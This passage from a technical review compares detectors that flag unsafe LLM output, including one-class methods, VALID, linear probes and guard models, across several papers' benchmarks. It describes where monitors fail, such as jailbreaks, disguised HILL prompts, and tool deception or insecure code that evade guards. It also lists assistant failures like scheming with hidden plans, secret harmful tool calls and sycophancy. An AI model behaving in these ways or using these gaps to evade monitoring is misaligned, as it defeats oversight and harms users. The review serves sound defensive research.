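ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training on safe text minimises the average of

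‖a − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term punishes errors in the reconstruction. The second punishes the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

The k-means algorithm then groups the safe texts into clusters. It alternates between assigning each text to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its texts.

FREQMASK-KM next counts how often each feature is active across all safe texts and keeps the most frequent ones. This choice is the mask m, a list of ones and zeros that all clusters share. To score a new text, the detector computes z, finds the nearest centre μ_c using all features, and adds up the differences on the kept features only:

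s(x) = ‖m ⊙ (z − μ_c)‖₁

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Suppose there are four features and the mask keeps the first three. A text with features (2, 0, 5, 6) whose nearest centre is (2, 1, 1, 0) scores 0 + 1 + 4 = 5. The value of 6 on the fourth feature counts when the detector looks for the nearest centre, but it adds nothing to the score.

LEARNEDMASK-LORA uses the same clusters but learns a separate mask for each. The mask has to rebuild the cluster's activations well with as few features as possible. The detector then adjusts the autoencoder to each cluster with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small corrections added to the large weight matrices. A correction of rank 8, for example, has about 164,000 adjustable numbers, against 67 million in a full matrix of 4,096 by 16,384. Chen and colleagues first tried refitting the full matrices on each cluster, but this made the reconstruction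 of held-out safe text worse. The score is what the adapted autoencoder fails to rebuild:

s(x) = ‖a − D_c(m_c ⊙ E_c(a))‖₂

This score can respond to features that the mask leaves out, unlike FREQMASK-KM's score. If an unsafe text strongly activates such a feature, the reconstruction lacks that part of the activation, so the error grows. This should help detect harm that appears in features safe text seldom uses. It helps less when the harm consists of familiar features in an unfamiliar combination, because the autoencoder may reconstruct those well.

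The experiments only partly support the idea that each cluster needs its own features. When Chen and colleagues gave FREQMASK-KM a separate frequency mask for each cluster, its average AUROC on the five larger models fell from 0.90 to 0.79. One possible reason is that scores from different clusters then add up different features but are compared against the same threshold. LEARNEDMASK-LORA has separate masks too and reached 0.91, so how a detector chooses and scores features also matters.

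### VALID: a guarantee for a model with one job

A chatbot for a narrow task has a much smaller range of acceptable answers than a general one. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health service's chatbot that a user tries to use for tax fraud. Their algorithm, VALID, compares the deployed model L with a guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain. G can be small. In a test on Shakespeare's plays, L had about 2 billion parameters and G had 33.7 million.

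L drafts a response y of N tokens to the prompt x, and VALID releases the draft if

log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ k·N

If the draft fails, L writes another. After T failures, VALID returns "Abstained". The case does not go to a reviewer, so for the user this amounts to a refusal.

Without the factor N, long answers would be rejected for their length alone, because the log-ratio grows with every token. In an example from Emde and colleagues, L assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token of two responses. G assigns 0.05 to each token of the in-domain response and 0.01 to each token of the other. The log-ratio per token is 1 for the in-domain response and about 3.3 for the other, so a threshold of k = 2 releases the in-domain response and rejects the other at any length.

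VALID comes with a bound that holds for every prompt, including one that an attacker has optimised. If M is the whole system, then

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

On each try, L drafts y with probability L(y|x), and VALID releases y only if that probability is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With at most T tries, the total chance of releasing y is therefore at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). If an attacker's prompt makes L very likely to write the forbidden answer, the ratio of L(y|x) to G(y) exceeds the threshold and VALID does not release the answer. The ratio stays low enough only if L is unlikely to write that answer. The prompt cannot affect G(y), because G does not take the prompt as input. For the out-of-domain response in the example, with ten tokens and one try, the bound is about 1 in 10¹⁴, while L alone would write the response with probability 1 in 10¹⁰.

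The bound applies to one exact sequence of words, but a forbidden answer has an enormous number of paraphrases. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all of them, so they use the largest bound in a finite collection of off-topic responses.

The guarantee also concerns whether an output is on topic, not whether it is harmful. Emde and colleagues mention a meal planner that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. Such a recipe may differ from a normal one in only a few words, and dividing by length dilutes the effect of those words, as it does with perplexity. VALID is a better fit when the dangerous answers are clearly outside the task.

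### Linear probes

The linear probe is the supervised counterpart of the Mahalanobis distance and can use the same activations. It estimates the probability that a text is unsafe as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

where w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts them on n labelled texts, with y = 1 for unsafe and y = 0 for safe, to minimise the binary cross-entropy:

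loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

A safe text with p = 0.1 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one with p = 0.9 adds 2.3, so confident errors dominate. Each training step changes w in proportion to (y − p)·a. A missed unsafe text therefore moves w towards its activations, and a safe text wrongly flagged as unsafe moves w away from its activations.

If safe and unsafe activations are both Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, the ideal weights are

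w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ is the mean of the unsafe texts and μ₀ that of the safe ones. The Mahalanobis distance already uses Σ and μ₀. The labels add only μ₁, but this gives the probe a direction to look in, the advantage that the supervised test had in the worked example with 100 dimensions.

### Guard models and their scores

A guard model is a whole LLM fine-tuned on labeled text, so it can learn distinctions that no single direction in another model's activations captures. Feng and colleagues replace a pretrained LLM's next-token prediction layer with a classifier head, a small final layer that outputs one score for the conversation. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, keeps the next-token layer and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe".

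A written verdict gives the operator one fixed trade-off between misses and false alarms. To get a score that a threshold can cut anywhere, *Trust The Typical* reads the logits, the raw numbers from which the model computes its token probabilities, for the two possible words:

p(unsafe) = exp(ℓ_unsafe) / (exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe))

If the logit is 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe", the written verdict is "safe", but the score for "unsafe" is 0.18. An operator who wants to miss fewer unsafe texts can set the threshold below 0.18 and flag this one, which isn't possible with the verdict alone. On one benchmark of offensive language, switching from the verdict to the score was alone enough to reduce the FPR@95 of a small Llama Guard model from 100% to 70%. Comparisons therefore understate a guard model's performance when they use only its written verdict but use a continuous score for the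 one-class detector.

Asking a model to write its rating as a number works less well. Feng and colleagues had instruction-tuned models with no special safety training rate conversations from 0 (extreme violation of a written policy) to 100 (full compliance). Some safe conversations also received low ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations share the lowest rating, any threshold that flags anything will exceed a 1% false-alarm budget. Five of the six models had zero recall at that budget.

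A supervised classifier can learn much of what counts as harmful from other models, as the research guard model of Feng and colleagues does. Its training set holds 85,164 labelled conversations and deliberately leaves out several kinds of failure. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. An LLM wrote the responses under instructions to show a given level of harmful intent. A second LLM then scored how harmful each response actually was, and that score determined whether the conversation was labelled safe or unsafe.

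In one conversation from the unsafe group, a user asks which countries have less intelligent people. The answer includes a warning that such comparisons are unfair, followed by a list of countries by average IQ. A detector can learn from cases like this that a disclaimer does not make an answer safe, but it also learns any consistent mistakes the judge makes.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Labelled unsafe text | Input | Data for fitting | Main work for each new text |
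|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, Gaussian mixture | None | Activations or another representation | Safe texts, more than there are dimensions for a full covariance | One matrix calculation per Gaussian |
| One-class SVM | None | Any representation | Safe texts | Comparison with every safe text that carries weight |
| Deep SVDD | None | Any representation | Safe texts | One pass through the trained network |
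| Perplexity | None | Text | Safe conversations for fine-tuning an LLM | One pass through that LLM |
| T3 | None | Text | About 40,000 safe texts in the paper | Three encoders and a neighbour search |
| FREQMASK-KM | None | Watched model's activations | About 206,000 safe texts per model in the paper | Autoencoder's encoder and nearest centre |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | None | Watched model's activations | The same | The same, then the cluster's own encoder and decoder |
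| VALID | None | Text and the watched model's token probabilities | Text from the domain for training the guide | One pass through the guide for each draft, and up to T drafts |
| Linear probe | Required | Activations | Safe and unsafe texts | One weighted sum |
| Guard model | Required | Text | Safe and unsafe texts, 85,164 conversations in the example above | One pass through an LLM |

"None" in the second column refers only to fitting. Several one-class detectors also have settings to choose, such as the layer, the number of clusters, the size of the mask or the value of γ. Picking the settings with the highest AUROC requires labelled unsafe text, so the resulting detector depends partly on unsafe examples even though it was fitted only on safe ones.

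The table shows how much safe text each paper used, but smaller sets may be enough. *Trust The Typical* reports an AUROC of about 0.9 with as few as 1,000 safe texts, although that figure comes from its own benchmarks.

Detectors that use the watched model's activations need little extra computation, because the model computes those activations anyway. Encoding one 4,096-dimensional vector into 16,384 features takes about 67 million multiplications, less than 1% of what a model with 8 billion parameters needs for a single token, and the linear probe takes only 4,096 multiplications. A guard model and the LLM that measures perplexity both have to process the entire text again.

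A company that rents a model through an online interface usually can't see its activations. It can use T3, a guard model or perplexity, or it can run the text through a second, open model and apply a Mahalanobis distance or a probe to that model's activations, which adds the computation of another reading. Text-based detectors keep working when the company changes the underlying model, though the new model's style may differ from the safe reference set. FREQMASK-KM needs a new autoencoder, new clusters and a new mask for every model. A probe needs new weights, which the company can fit by running the old labelled texts through the new model.

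## Experiments on familiar kinds of harm

Two papers tested one-class detectors on well-known kinds of harm and reached opposite results. Chen and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on labelled examples of harm caught far more unsafe text than any detector fitted to safe text alone. *Trust The Typical* (ICLR 2026) reported that its detector, T3, which learned only from safe prompts, often outperformed guard models trained on harmful ones. Each team tested its own detectors. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the papers compare, where their texts come from and how they score the guard models.

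### The same activations with and without labels

Chen and colleagues compared their detectors on six open models, using activations from the last token of each model's response. The unsafe examples, about 314,000 per model, came from BeaverTails (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (toxic and hateful language) and HarmBench (jailbreak prompts from eight attack algorithms). The safe set combined maths, programming, general knowledge and everyday instructions with the safe parts of the same three benchmarks. For HarmBench, these were the attacks that the model correctly refused. The team fitted each one-class detector on 80% of the safe set and measured false alarms on the remaining 20%.

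The table gives the results for three of the models, averaged over the three benchmarks. Each cell shows AUROC, then recall at 5% FPR.

| Detector | Ministral-8B | LLaMA3-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (supervised) | 0.993 / 96% | 0.972 / 91% | 0.990 / 95% |
| FREQMASK-KM | 0.914 / 68% | 0.937 / 46% | 0.900 / 54% |
| LEARNEDMASK-LORA | 0.896 / 69% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.919 / 72% |
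| Gaussian mixture | 0.881 / 66% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.925 / 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 / 46% | 0.913 / 41% | 0.843 / 42% |
| One-class SVM | 0.829 / 69% | 0.841 / 19% | 0.850 / 57% |

On the five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the probe has an AUROC of 0.972 to 0.993, and the best one-class method has an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.942. Chen and colleagues consider this gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 acceptable where labelled harm is an unreliable guide to future harm. The gap is much larger at a 5% FPR, where the probe catches 22 to 45 percentage points more unsafe text than the best one-class method on the same model. The one-class method misses five to nine times as much unsafe text as the probe.

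Even this comparison overstates how well the one-class methods would work in practice, because the best one varies by model and a team needs unsafe text to identify it. The one-class SVM has the highest recall of them all on Ministral-8B but only 19% recall on LLaMA3-8B. A team that used LEARNEDMASK-LORA for every model would get an average recall of 62% on the five larger models, compared with 94% for the probe.

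The AUROC is also a poor guide to recall within a single method. FREQMASK-KM has a higher AUROC on LLaMA3-8B than on Ministral-8B, but its recall is 22 points lower. Among supervised detectors, a small difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in recall. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares several ways of finding a direction in a model's activations that marks harmful intent. Across 12 models, one method averages an AUROC of 0.982 and another 0.962. At a 1% FPR, the first catches 80% of harmful examples and the second 61%.

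Results on Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest of Chen and colleagues' models, show why the labels help so much. No one-class method exceeds an AUROC of 0.80 or catches more than 36% of unsafe text, while the probe reads the same activations and reaches an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 88%. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate most unsafe text from safe text, although the paper attributes the weak one-class results to the quality of the model's representation. Like the distance test in the worked example, the one-class detectors cannot use the direction in which unsafe text differs from safe text.

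Chen and colleagues present the probe as a ceiling because they trained it on the same kinds of harm they tested it on. Reaching that ceiling may not take many labels, since the direction with an AUROC of 0.982 in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

### T3 against guard models

*Trust The Typical* tests detectors of prompts. The team fitted T3 to about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions for chatbots, such as Alpaca and Dolly. They tested it on held-out prompts from the same collections and up to 10,000 harmful texts from each benchmark. The table compares T3 with two guard models, DuoGuard and PolyGuard, on six of the benchmarks. OffensEval contains offensive tweets, CivilComments contains toxic reader comments, and the other four contain harmful requests. Each cell gives the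 AUROC, then the reported FPR@95.

| Benchmark | T3 with Gaussian mixture | T3 with one-class SVM | DuoGuard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 / 3% | 0.994 / 2% | 0.827 / 75% | 0.783 / 53% |
| CivilComments | 0.925 / 21% | 0.968 / 17% | 0.879 / 67% | 0.790 / 54% |
| AdvBench | 0.968 / 16% | 0.958 / 17% | 0.824 / 93% | 0.867 / 67% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 / 67% | 0.810 / 59% | 0.801 / 96% | 0.860 / 65% |
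| BeaverTails | 0.728 / 78% | 0.608 / 88% | 0.853 / 81% | 0.807 / 73% |
| XSTest | 0.679 / 81% | 0.580 / 88% | 0.842 / 78% | 0.801 / 87% |

T3's best result is an FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval, and it also does very well on AdvBench, a set of bluntly worded harmful instructions. On BeaverTails and XSTest it ranks texts much less accurately than either guard model. XSTest was likely to be difficult for T3 because its harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones. BeaverTails consists largely of ordinary questions, and T3 may also rate its harmful questions as typical because of toxic text in the reference set. An appendix lists HH-RLHF as a further source of that set, and the paper says that the supposedly safe examples in HH-RLHF contain a lot of toxic text. No detector in the table does well on BeaverTails or XSTest by the stricter measure, with every FPR@95 at 73% or more.

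The paper's headline comparisons also use a weaker baseline than others in its own results. On OffensEval, it compares T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for "the best baseline", DuoGuard, although PolyGuard scored 53% and Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier for online comments, scored 52%. On another benchmark of hateful language, it compares T3's 3.5% with DuoGuard's 61.7%, although Perspective scored 10.7%. On CivilComments, Perspective did slightly better than T3, with an AUROC of 0.971 and an FPR@95 of 14%.

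The FPR@95 figures in *Trust The Typical* have a further problem. The paper explains the measure in the usual way, but its numbers fit the reverse definition, which is common in out-of-distribution research. Under that definition, FPR@95 is the share of harmful prompts that get through when the threshold releases 95% of safe ones. In one test, with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, T3's figure is 4.35%, which is 2 out of 46. No whole number out of 250 gives the same percentage. On HarmBench, every detector's figure is a multiple of 0.5%, which is expected with 200 harmful prompts but unlikely with 15,000 safe ones.

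If the reverse definition applies throughout, T3 catches 98% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval at a 5% false positive rate, but only 12% to 22% of the harmful questions in BeaverTails. Lower reported figures are better under either definition, so the ranking of the detectors stays the same.

### Guards built for a different job

Chen and colleagues trained their supervised detector on labelled examples of the kind of harm it was tested on. *Trust The Typical* used guard models as released, with no training on the benchmarks' labels. The guards' policies may also differ from the benchmarks'. For example, a guard that screens for dangerous requests can reasonably let through an insulting tweet, which is offensive but does not ask a chatbot for anything dangerous. Perspective's results on comments and tweets suggest that a supervised classifier with more suitable training does much better.

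*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence of how much suitable training matters. It tests a monitor that uses scores from a supervised classifier and limits false alarms. For FineHarm, a dataset of harmful responses, the scores came from a small model fine-tuned to detect harm token by token. For conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, the scores came from Llama Guard as released. The monitor kept false alarms within the limit on both datasets, but the share of harm it caught depended strongly on whether the classifier's training suited the task. The datasets also differ in other ways, so training may not explain all of the difference in harm caught.

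The results of *Trust The Typical* therefore don't show whether a one-class detector can beat a supervised classifier trained on the relevant harm. The paper compares T3 with guard models that an operator could download and use without labelling anything. The comparison is useful to an operator with no labelled examples, but it doesn't measure how much labels would improve detection.

### Recognising harm or recognising the dataset

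In the toxicity tests, the harmful texts are mostly tweets and comments, while the safe texts are instructions to a chatbot, so the two sets differ in length, topic, punctuation and tone as well as in harmfulness. A detector that flagged 98% of all tweets, friendly or offensive, and 5% of instructions would score very well on this test without recognising offence. The natural control is to score inoffensive tweets from the same benchmark, but *Trust The Typical* takes its safe texts from the instruction collections.

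The same problem affects the paper's test on specialised fields. T3 reaches an AUROC of 0.998 on harmful prompts about human resources, but the safe prompts are general. A detector that flagged any mention of hiring or payroll could score well on this test, and a company using it to screen an HR chatbot would get a false alarm for almost every question.

WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts labelled by harm. In its test on this collection, the paper counts a prompt as harmful if WildGuardMix labels it either harmful or adversarial, meaning written in the style of an attack. A harmless request written as a jailbreak therefore counts as harmful. This lowers the score of a guard that correctly releases the request and raises T3's score for detecting the unusual style. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part is 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.78 for PolyGuard.

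*Trust The Typical* argues that T3 can also catch attacks that look like safe text, based on the test with 46 harmful prompts that an attack method called HILL had rewritten as students' questions. T3 separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.98. However, HILL rewrites every request in a similar way, so T3 may have detected the rewriting rather than the harm. Testing T3 on harmless questions rewritten by the same method would show which it detected.

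T3's large lead disappears in the tests that take both classes from one source. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, T3's AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 is about the same as DuoGuard's 0.93. On HH-RLHF, where the preferred responses are treated as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, T3 and the guard models all perform close to chance. The HH-RLHF result is weak evidence about harm, because people can prefer one response to another for reasons unrelated to safety, and the two responses often differ by only a few words.

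Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by including the safe parts of the harmful benchmarks in their safe set, but they do not remove it. They test each kind of harm against the entire safe set, so the detectors also get credit for telling hate speech from algebra. With several safe sources, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs against each source, weighted by its share of the safe texts:

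AUROC = w₁·AUROC₁ + … + w_m·AUROC_m

Suppose 40% of the safe texts were maths and code, and both kinds of detector ranked all of these below the unsafe texts. A one-class detector with an overall AUROC of 0.91 would then have an AUROC of 0.85 without the maths and code, because (0.91 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.85. A probe with an overall AUROC of 0.98 would have about 0.97. The gap would grow from 0.07 to almost 0.12, so easy safe texts can make the two detectors look more alike than they are.

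The mixed sources may also help the probe especially, since its labels let it learn what unsafe text from each benchmark looks like. On HarmBench, the safe examples are refusals, so the probe can score better just by learning to tell refusals from answers. It is unclear how much of its lead comes from such shortcuts. The one-class detectors can also react to a text's source. Before calibration with a few labels, FREQMASK-KM flagged most harmless text from two new datasets on four of the six models.

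### Yes-or-no verdicts and batches

*Trust The Typical* converted the verdicts of several guard models into fixed numbers because those models did not produce a continuous score. For Llama Guard, "safe" became a safety score of 0.9, and "unsafe" became 0.1 or 0.05. This makes the FPR@95 almost meaningless. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags only 1% of safe ones. To catch 95%, it would also have to flag prompts it labeled "safe". Those all have the same score, so it would flag every prompt, and its FPR@95 would be 100%.

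Under the reverse definition, a guard gets 100% if it flags more than 5% of safe prompts, even if it catches every harmful one. Under either definition, a guard that gets 100% may still be good. Llama Guard's standard verdicts got 100% on all six toxicity benchmarks.

Giving only yes-or-no verdicts lowers a guard's AUROC less. For such verdicts, the AUROC is the average of recall and the share of safe texts released, which is (0.90 + 0.99)/2 = 0.945 for the guard in the example. But it still doesn't reflect whether the guard is more confident about some texts than others. When the team used Llama Guard's token probabilities for OffensEval, its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.82. DuoGuard already had a continuous score and reached only 0.83, so the conversion of scores to verdicts explains only part of T3's lead on that benchmark.

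PolyGuard judges a prompt together with a response, so the team attached the same refusal to every prompt. This made the inputs comparable but put PolyGuard at a different disadvantage, because it lacked the evidence that a real response would have provided.

T3 may have gained from the two features that depend on the rest of the batch, and the conference slides for *Trust The Typical* describe the test data as a mixture. In a separate experiment without these features, T3's FPR@95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%, while its AUROC stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. If these figures follow the reverse definition, this version catches 65% to 79% of harmful texts at a 5% FPR. The experiment covers the benchmarks on which T3 performs better. Its results are much closer than T3's headline results to those of Chen and colleagues' one-class detectors.

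### Labels for prompts and labels for responses

The two papers also differ in what they score, which affects what counts as a miss. *Trust The Typical* scores prompts, while Chen and colleagues score activations from responses. Under the pass rate that Wang and colleagues define, an input guard misses whenever it lets a malicious request through, even if the model then refuses it. An output guard misses only when it fails to flag harmful content in the response.

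Chen and colleagues' results may partly reflect the prompts, however. The models wrote new responses, but the labels for BeaverTails and ToxiGen seem to come from the datasets, because the number of unsafe examples is about the same for every model even though the models probably differ in how often they refuse. If the labels do come from the datasets, a polite refusal of a harmful request counts as unsafe, and flagging it counts as a correct detection. Since the last token's activations also reflect the prompt, a probe could score well by detecting harmful requests, whatever the model answered. An operator who wants to block only harmful answers would need labels for the answers.

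*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses a design that could distinguish some of these effects. It tests five supervised classifiers on the prompt alone and on the prompt with its response, both as released and after fine-tuning on the paper's labelled prompt-response pairs. Only 3.7% of the pairs are harmful, so the paper puts more weight on precision and recall for the harmful class than on AUROC. Running the same tests on a one-class detector fitted to the safe pairs would compare it with the supervised classifiers on identical text, before and after they are fine-tuned.

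### Which conclusions survive

For harm that a team has already labelled, the evidence favours the supervised classifier. Chen and colleagues gave both kinds of detector the same activations and a continuous score, and the supervised probe had much higher recall on all six models. The probe was trained on the kinds of harm it was tested on, which is fair here because a team would have labels for familiar harm. The size of the gap is less certain because the safe texts were mixed and the labels for responses were doubtful, and it may differ in live traffic.

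T3's results support a narrower claim than its paper makes. A detector built only from safe text can beat released guard models on text that looks unlike its reference set, especially if the guard models' policies were written for something else. Such a detector can be useful when everything unusual is unwelcome, as in a chatbot with one narrow task. On BeaverTails, where harmful requests read like ordinary questions, T3's two versions reached AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.61. DuoGuard reached 0.85 without training on T3's safe texts or on labels from the team that ran the test.

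## Experiments on kinds of harm missing from the training data

Supervised classifiers have an advantage on familiar harm because they learned from similar examples. To measure how much of that advantage remains on new harm, researchers need unsafe text of a kind the detector wasn't trained on. This is hard to find for off-the-shelf guard models because developers have already trained them on vast safety datasets. A researcher would have to discover several kinds of failure that none of the datasets cover, and developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on them.

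*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public benchmarks but 33.8% on novel prompts, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The paper suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have contained benchmark prompts. If so, the 91.0% was inflated, and the drop overstates how much harder the novel prompts were.

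### A benchmark with deliberate gaps

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by training their own guard models on data that excludes seven kinds of failure. They then test the guards on those seven with their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). In four, the prompts are unlike the training data: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about tools (functions the assistant can call, such as sending an e-mail), and requests for code that the assistant answers with insecure code. In the other three, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are unusual.

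To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues had an LLM search samples of the training data for each failure. It found matches in under 1% of the guard's training conversations for most types, but in 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for "controlling" responses, which steer users into harming themselves. They attribute most matches to mistakes by the judge. The pretraining data for the models underneath the guards may still have described all seven failures. They argue in response that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training.

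The table gives recall for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
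| Missing tools | Invents a tool or hides a failed call | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly makes a harmful call | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and hides the plan | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of being truthful | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
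| Controlling | Steers the user into harmful choices | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar harm | | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

The paper's averages are higher because they include familiar harm as an eighth test set. They are 38.8% for the guard alone, 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance added, and 45.7% with both extra scores. On the seven held-out types, the guard alone catches less than a third of the harm, and adding both scores raises that by about eight percentage points.

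Nearly all of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling responses, where the guard already caught a good share of cases. On the two kinds of tool deception and on insecure code, average recall stays at about 1%. In one tool deception conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Every sentence is ordinary, and the conversation is harmful only because the assistant's answer contradicts the error.

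Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations of a larger guard, built on Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations mostly lie along one line in these activations, from safe to unsafe. The team reports that Mahalanobis distance helps most with failures far from that line, including insecure code. But they measure improvement relative to the guard's original recall, so a rise from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code counts as infinite. In percentage points, recall rose by 22 for jailbreaks and 19 for scheming, but by no more than about 3 for the tool and code failures.

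### How the scores are combined

A Mahalanobis distance in these tests is typically between 50 and 100, and the guard's raw score is much smaller. Feng and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ·S_OOD(x)

where S_OOD is the score for unfamiliarity and λ controls how much it counts. When they use both perplexity and distance, they normalise the two scores and average them first. They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar harm at a 1% FPR. Tuning λ on the held-out failures would have given better-looking results, but those failures would no longer have been unseen. An operator couldn't do it either, because nobody has examples of a harm that has not yet appeared. The steady 91% on familiar harm is therefore a result of how the team set λ. Choosing λ this way also takes labelled unsafe text.

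When the two scores are added, the guard's confidence that an output is safe can cancel out a high distance. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the combined threshold is 6. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80 gets −1 + 8 = 7, so the system flags it. A lie about a tool with a guard score of −6 and a distance of 85 gets −6 + 8.5 = 2.5 and passes, although it is the more unusual of the two. Feng and colleagues justify their method as a way to flag whatever looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but that would require a separate threshold for each score. The two detectors would then have to share the budget for false alarms.

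The sum can still flag text for being unfamiliar, but it sometimes flags far too much. With Mahalanobis distance added, the system flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili.

### One-class detectors on their own

MOOD shows what a one-class score adds to a supervised classifier, but it doesn't report results for perplexity or Mahalanobis distance alone, even in the appendix. The only uncertainty score that Feng and colleagues test by itself comes from asking an instruction-tuned model how sure it is that a conversation is acceptable. With Gemma 2 9B, this score catches an average of 7% of the held-out harm. Because the score comes from prompting a model, the result is weak evidence about detectors fitted to safe text.

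Even the combined results depend partly on labels, because the Mahalanobis distance uses the trained guard's activations. With the pretrained model's activations, average recall on the held-out types was 32% to 33%, barely above the guard's 31.3%. Perplexity raised recall to 36.3%, so the scores that used no unsafe labels added at most five points.

Tests on prompts provide some evidence for a direct comparison. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, then tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks. They also tested windowed perplexity, which flags unusual wording and needs no examples of attacks. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on real users' prompts, the probe's average recall ranged from 19% to 42% across the four models, and perplexity's from 9% to 17%.

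Perplexity, the safe-only score, did better than the probe on one family of attacks, SAA, which append an odd string of characters to the request. It caught all of these attacks on three models and a quarter on the fourth, while the probe caught none on any model. Fluent attacks were much harder for perplexity to detect, and it was the weaker detector overall. But it caught attacks that the probe missed, and this failure is not apparent from the probe's AUROC of 0.88 to 0.95 across all families.

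### Larger models and more varied labels

A developer could also respond to new harm by using a larger guard model or labelling more kinds of harm. The next table compares these options by average recall on the seven held-out types, again at a 1% FPR. For the last column, Feng and colleagues added six of the seven types to the guard's training data and tested the guard on the seventh, repeating this for each type.

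| Underlying model | Guard alone | Guard with perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | Guard trained on the six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |

The paper emphasises that a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both extra scores matches a guard twenty times its size. This is true for Qwen, although the larger guard still catches more of the familiar kinds of harm (88.6% against 84.2%). With Gemma, the smallest guard with both scores does worse than the 27B guard alone, and the extra scores barely help at 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that poor training settings are the cause, since they used the same ones at every size. Until someone tests this, the evidence that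 the combination keeps improving with size comes from only one family of models.

On all six models, training on other kinds of failure raised recall more than adding the one-class scores did. But this training required 8,000 to 9,700 extra unsafe conversations, while the one-class scores required none. Part of the gain also comes from similarities between the kinds of failure. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the 9B guard's training data raised its recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

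Feng and colleagues tested whether training on a variety of harms helps, or whether it only helps when one of them resembles the missing harm. They trained six guards, each with one extra type of harm, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. They then compared this with a single guard trained on all six types. On Gemma 2 9B, the single guard did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), slightly worse on jailbreaks, and about the same on most others. Recall on insecure code was under 2% with both methods. The team concludes that variety helps with some failures but is not a reliable solution.

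That conclusion may be slightly too pessimistic. Each of the six guards can flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they can flag up to 6%, while the single guard stays at 1%. Matching their recall with fewer false alarms is an improvement. But the familiar safe conversations come from general chat prompts, so a guard that had learned to flag every conversation involving tools would do well on the tool tests without showing a higher false positive rate.

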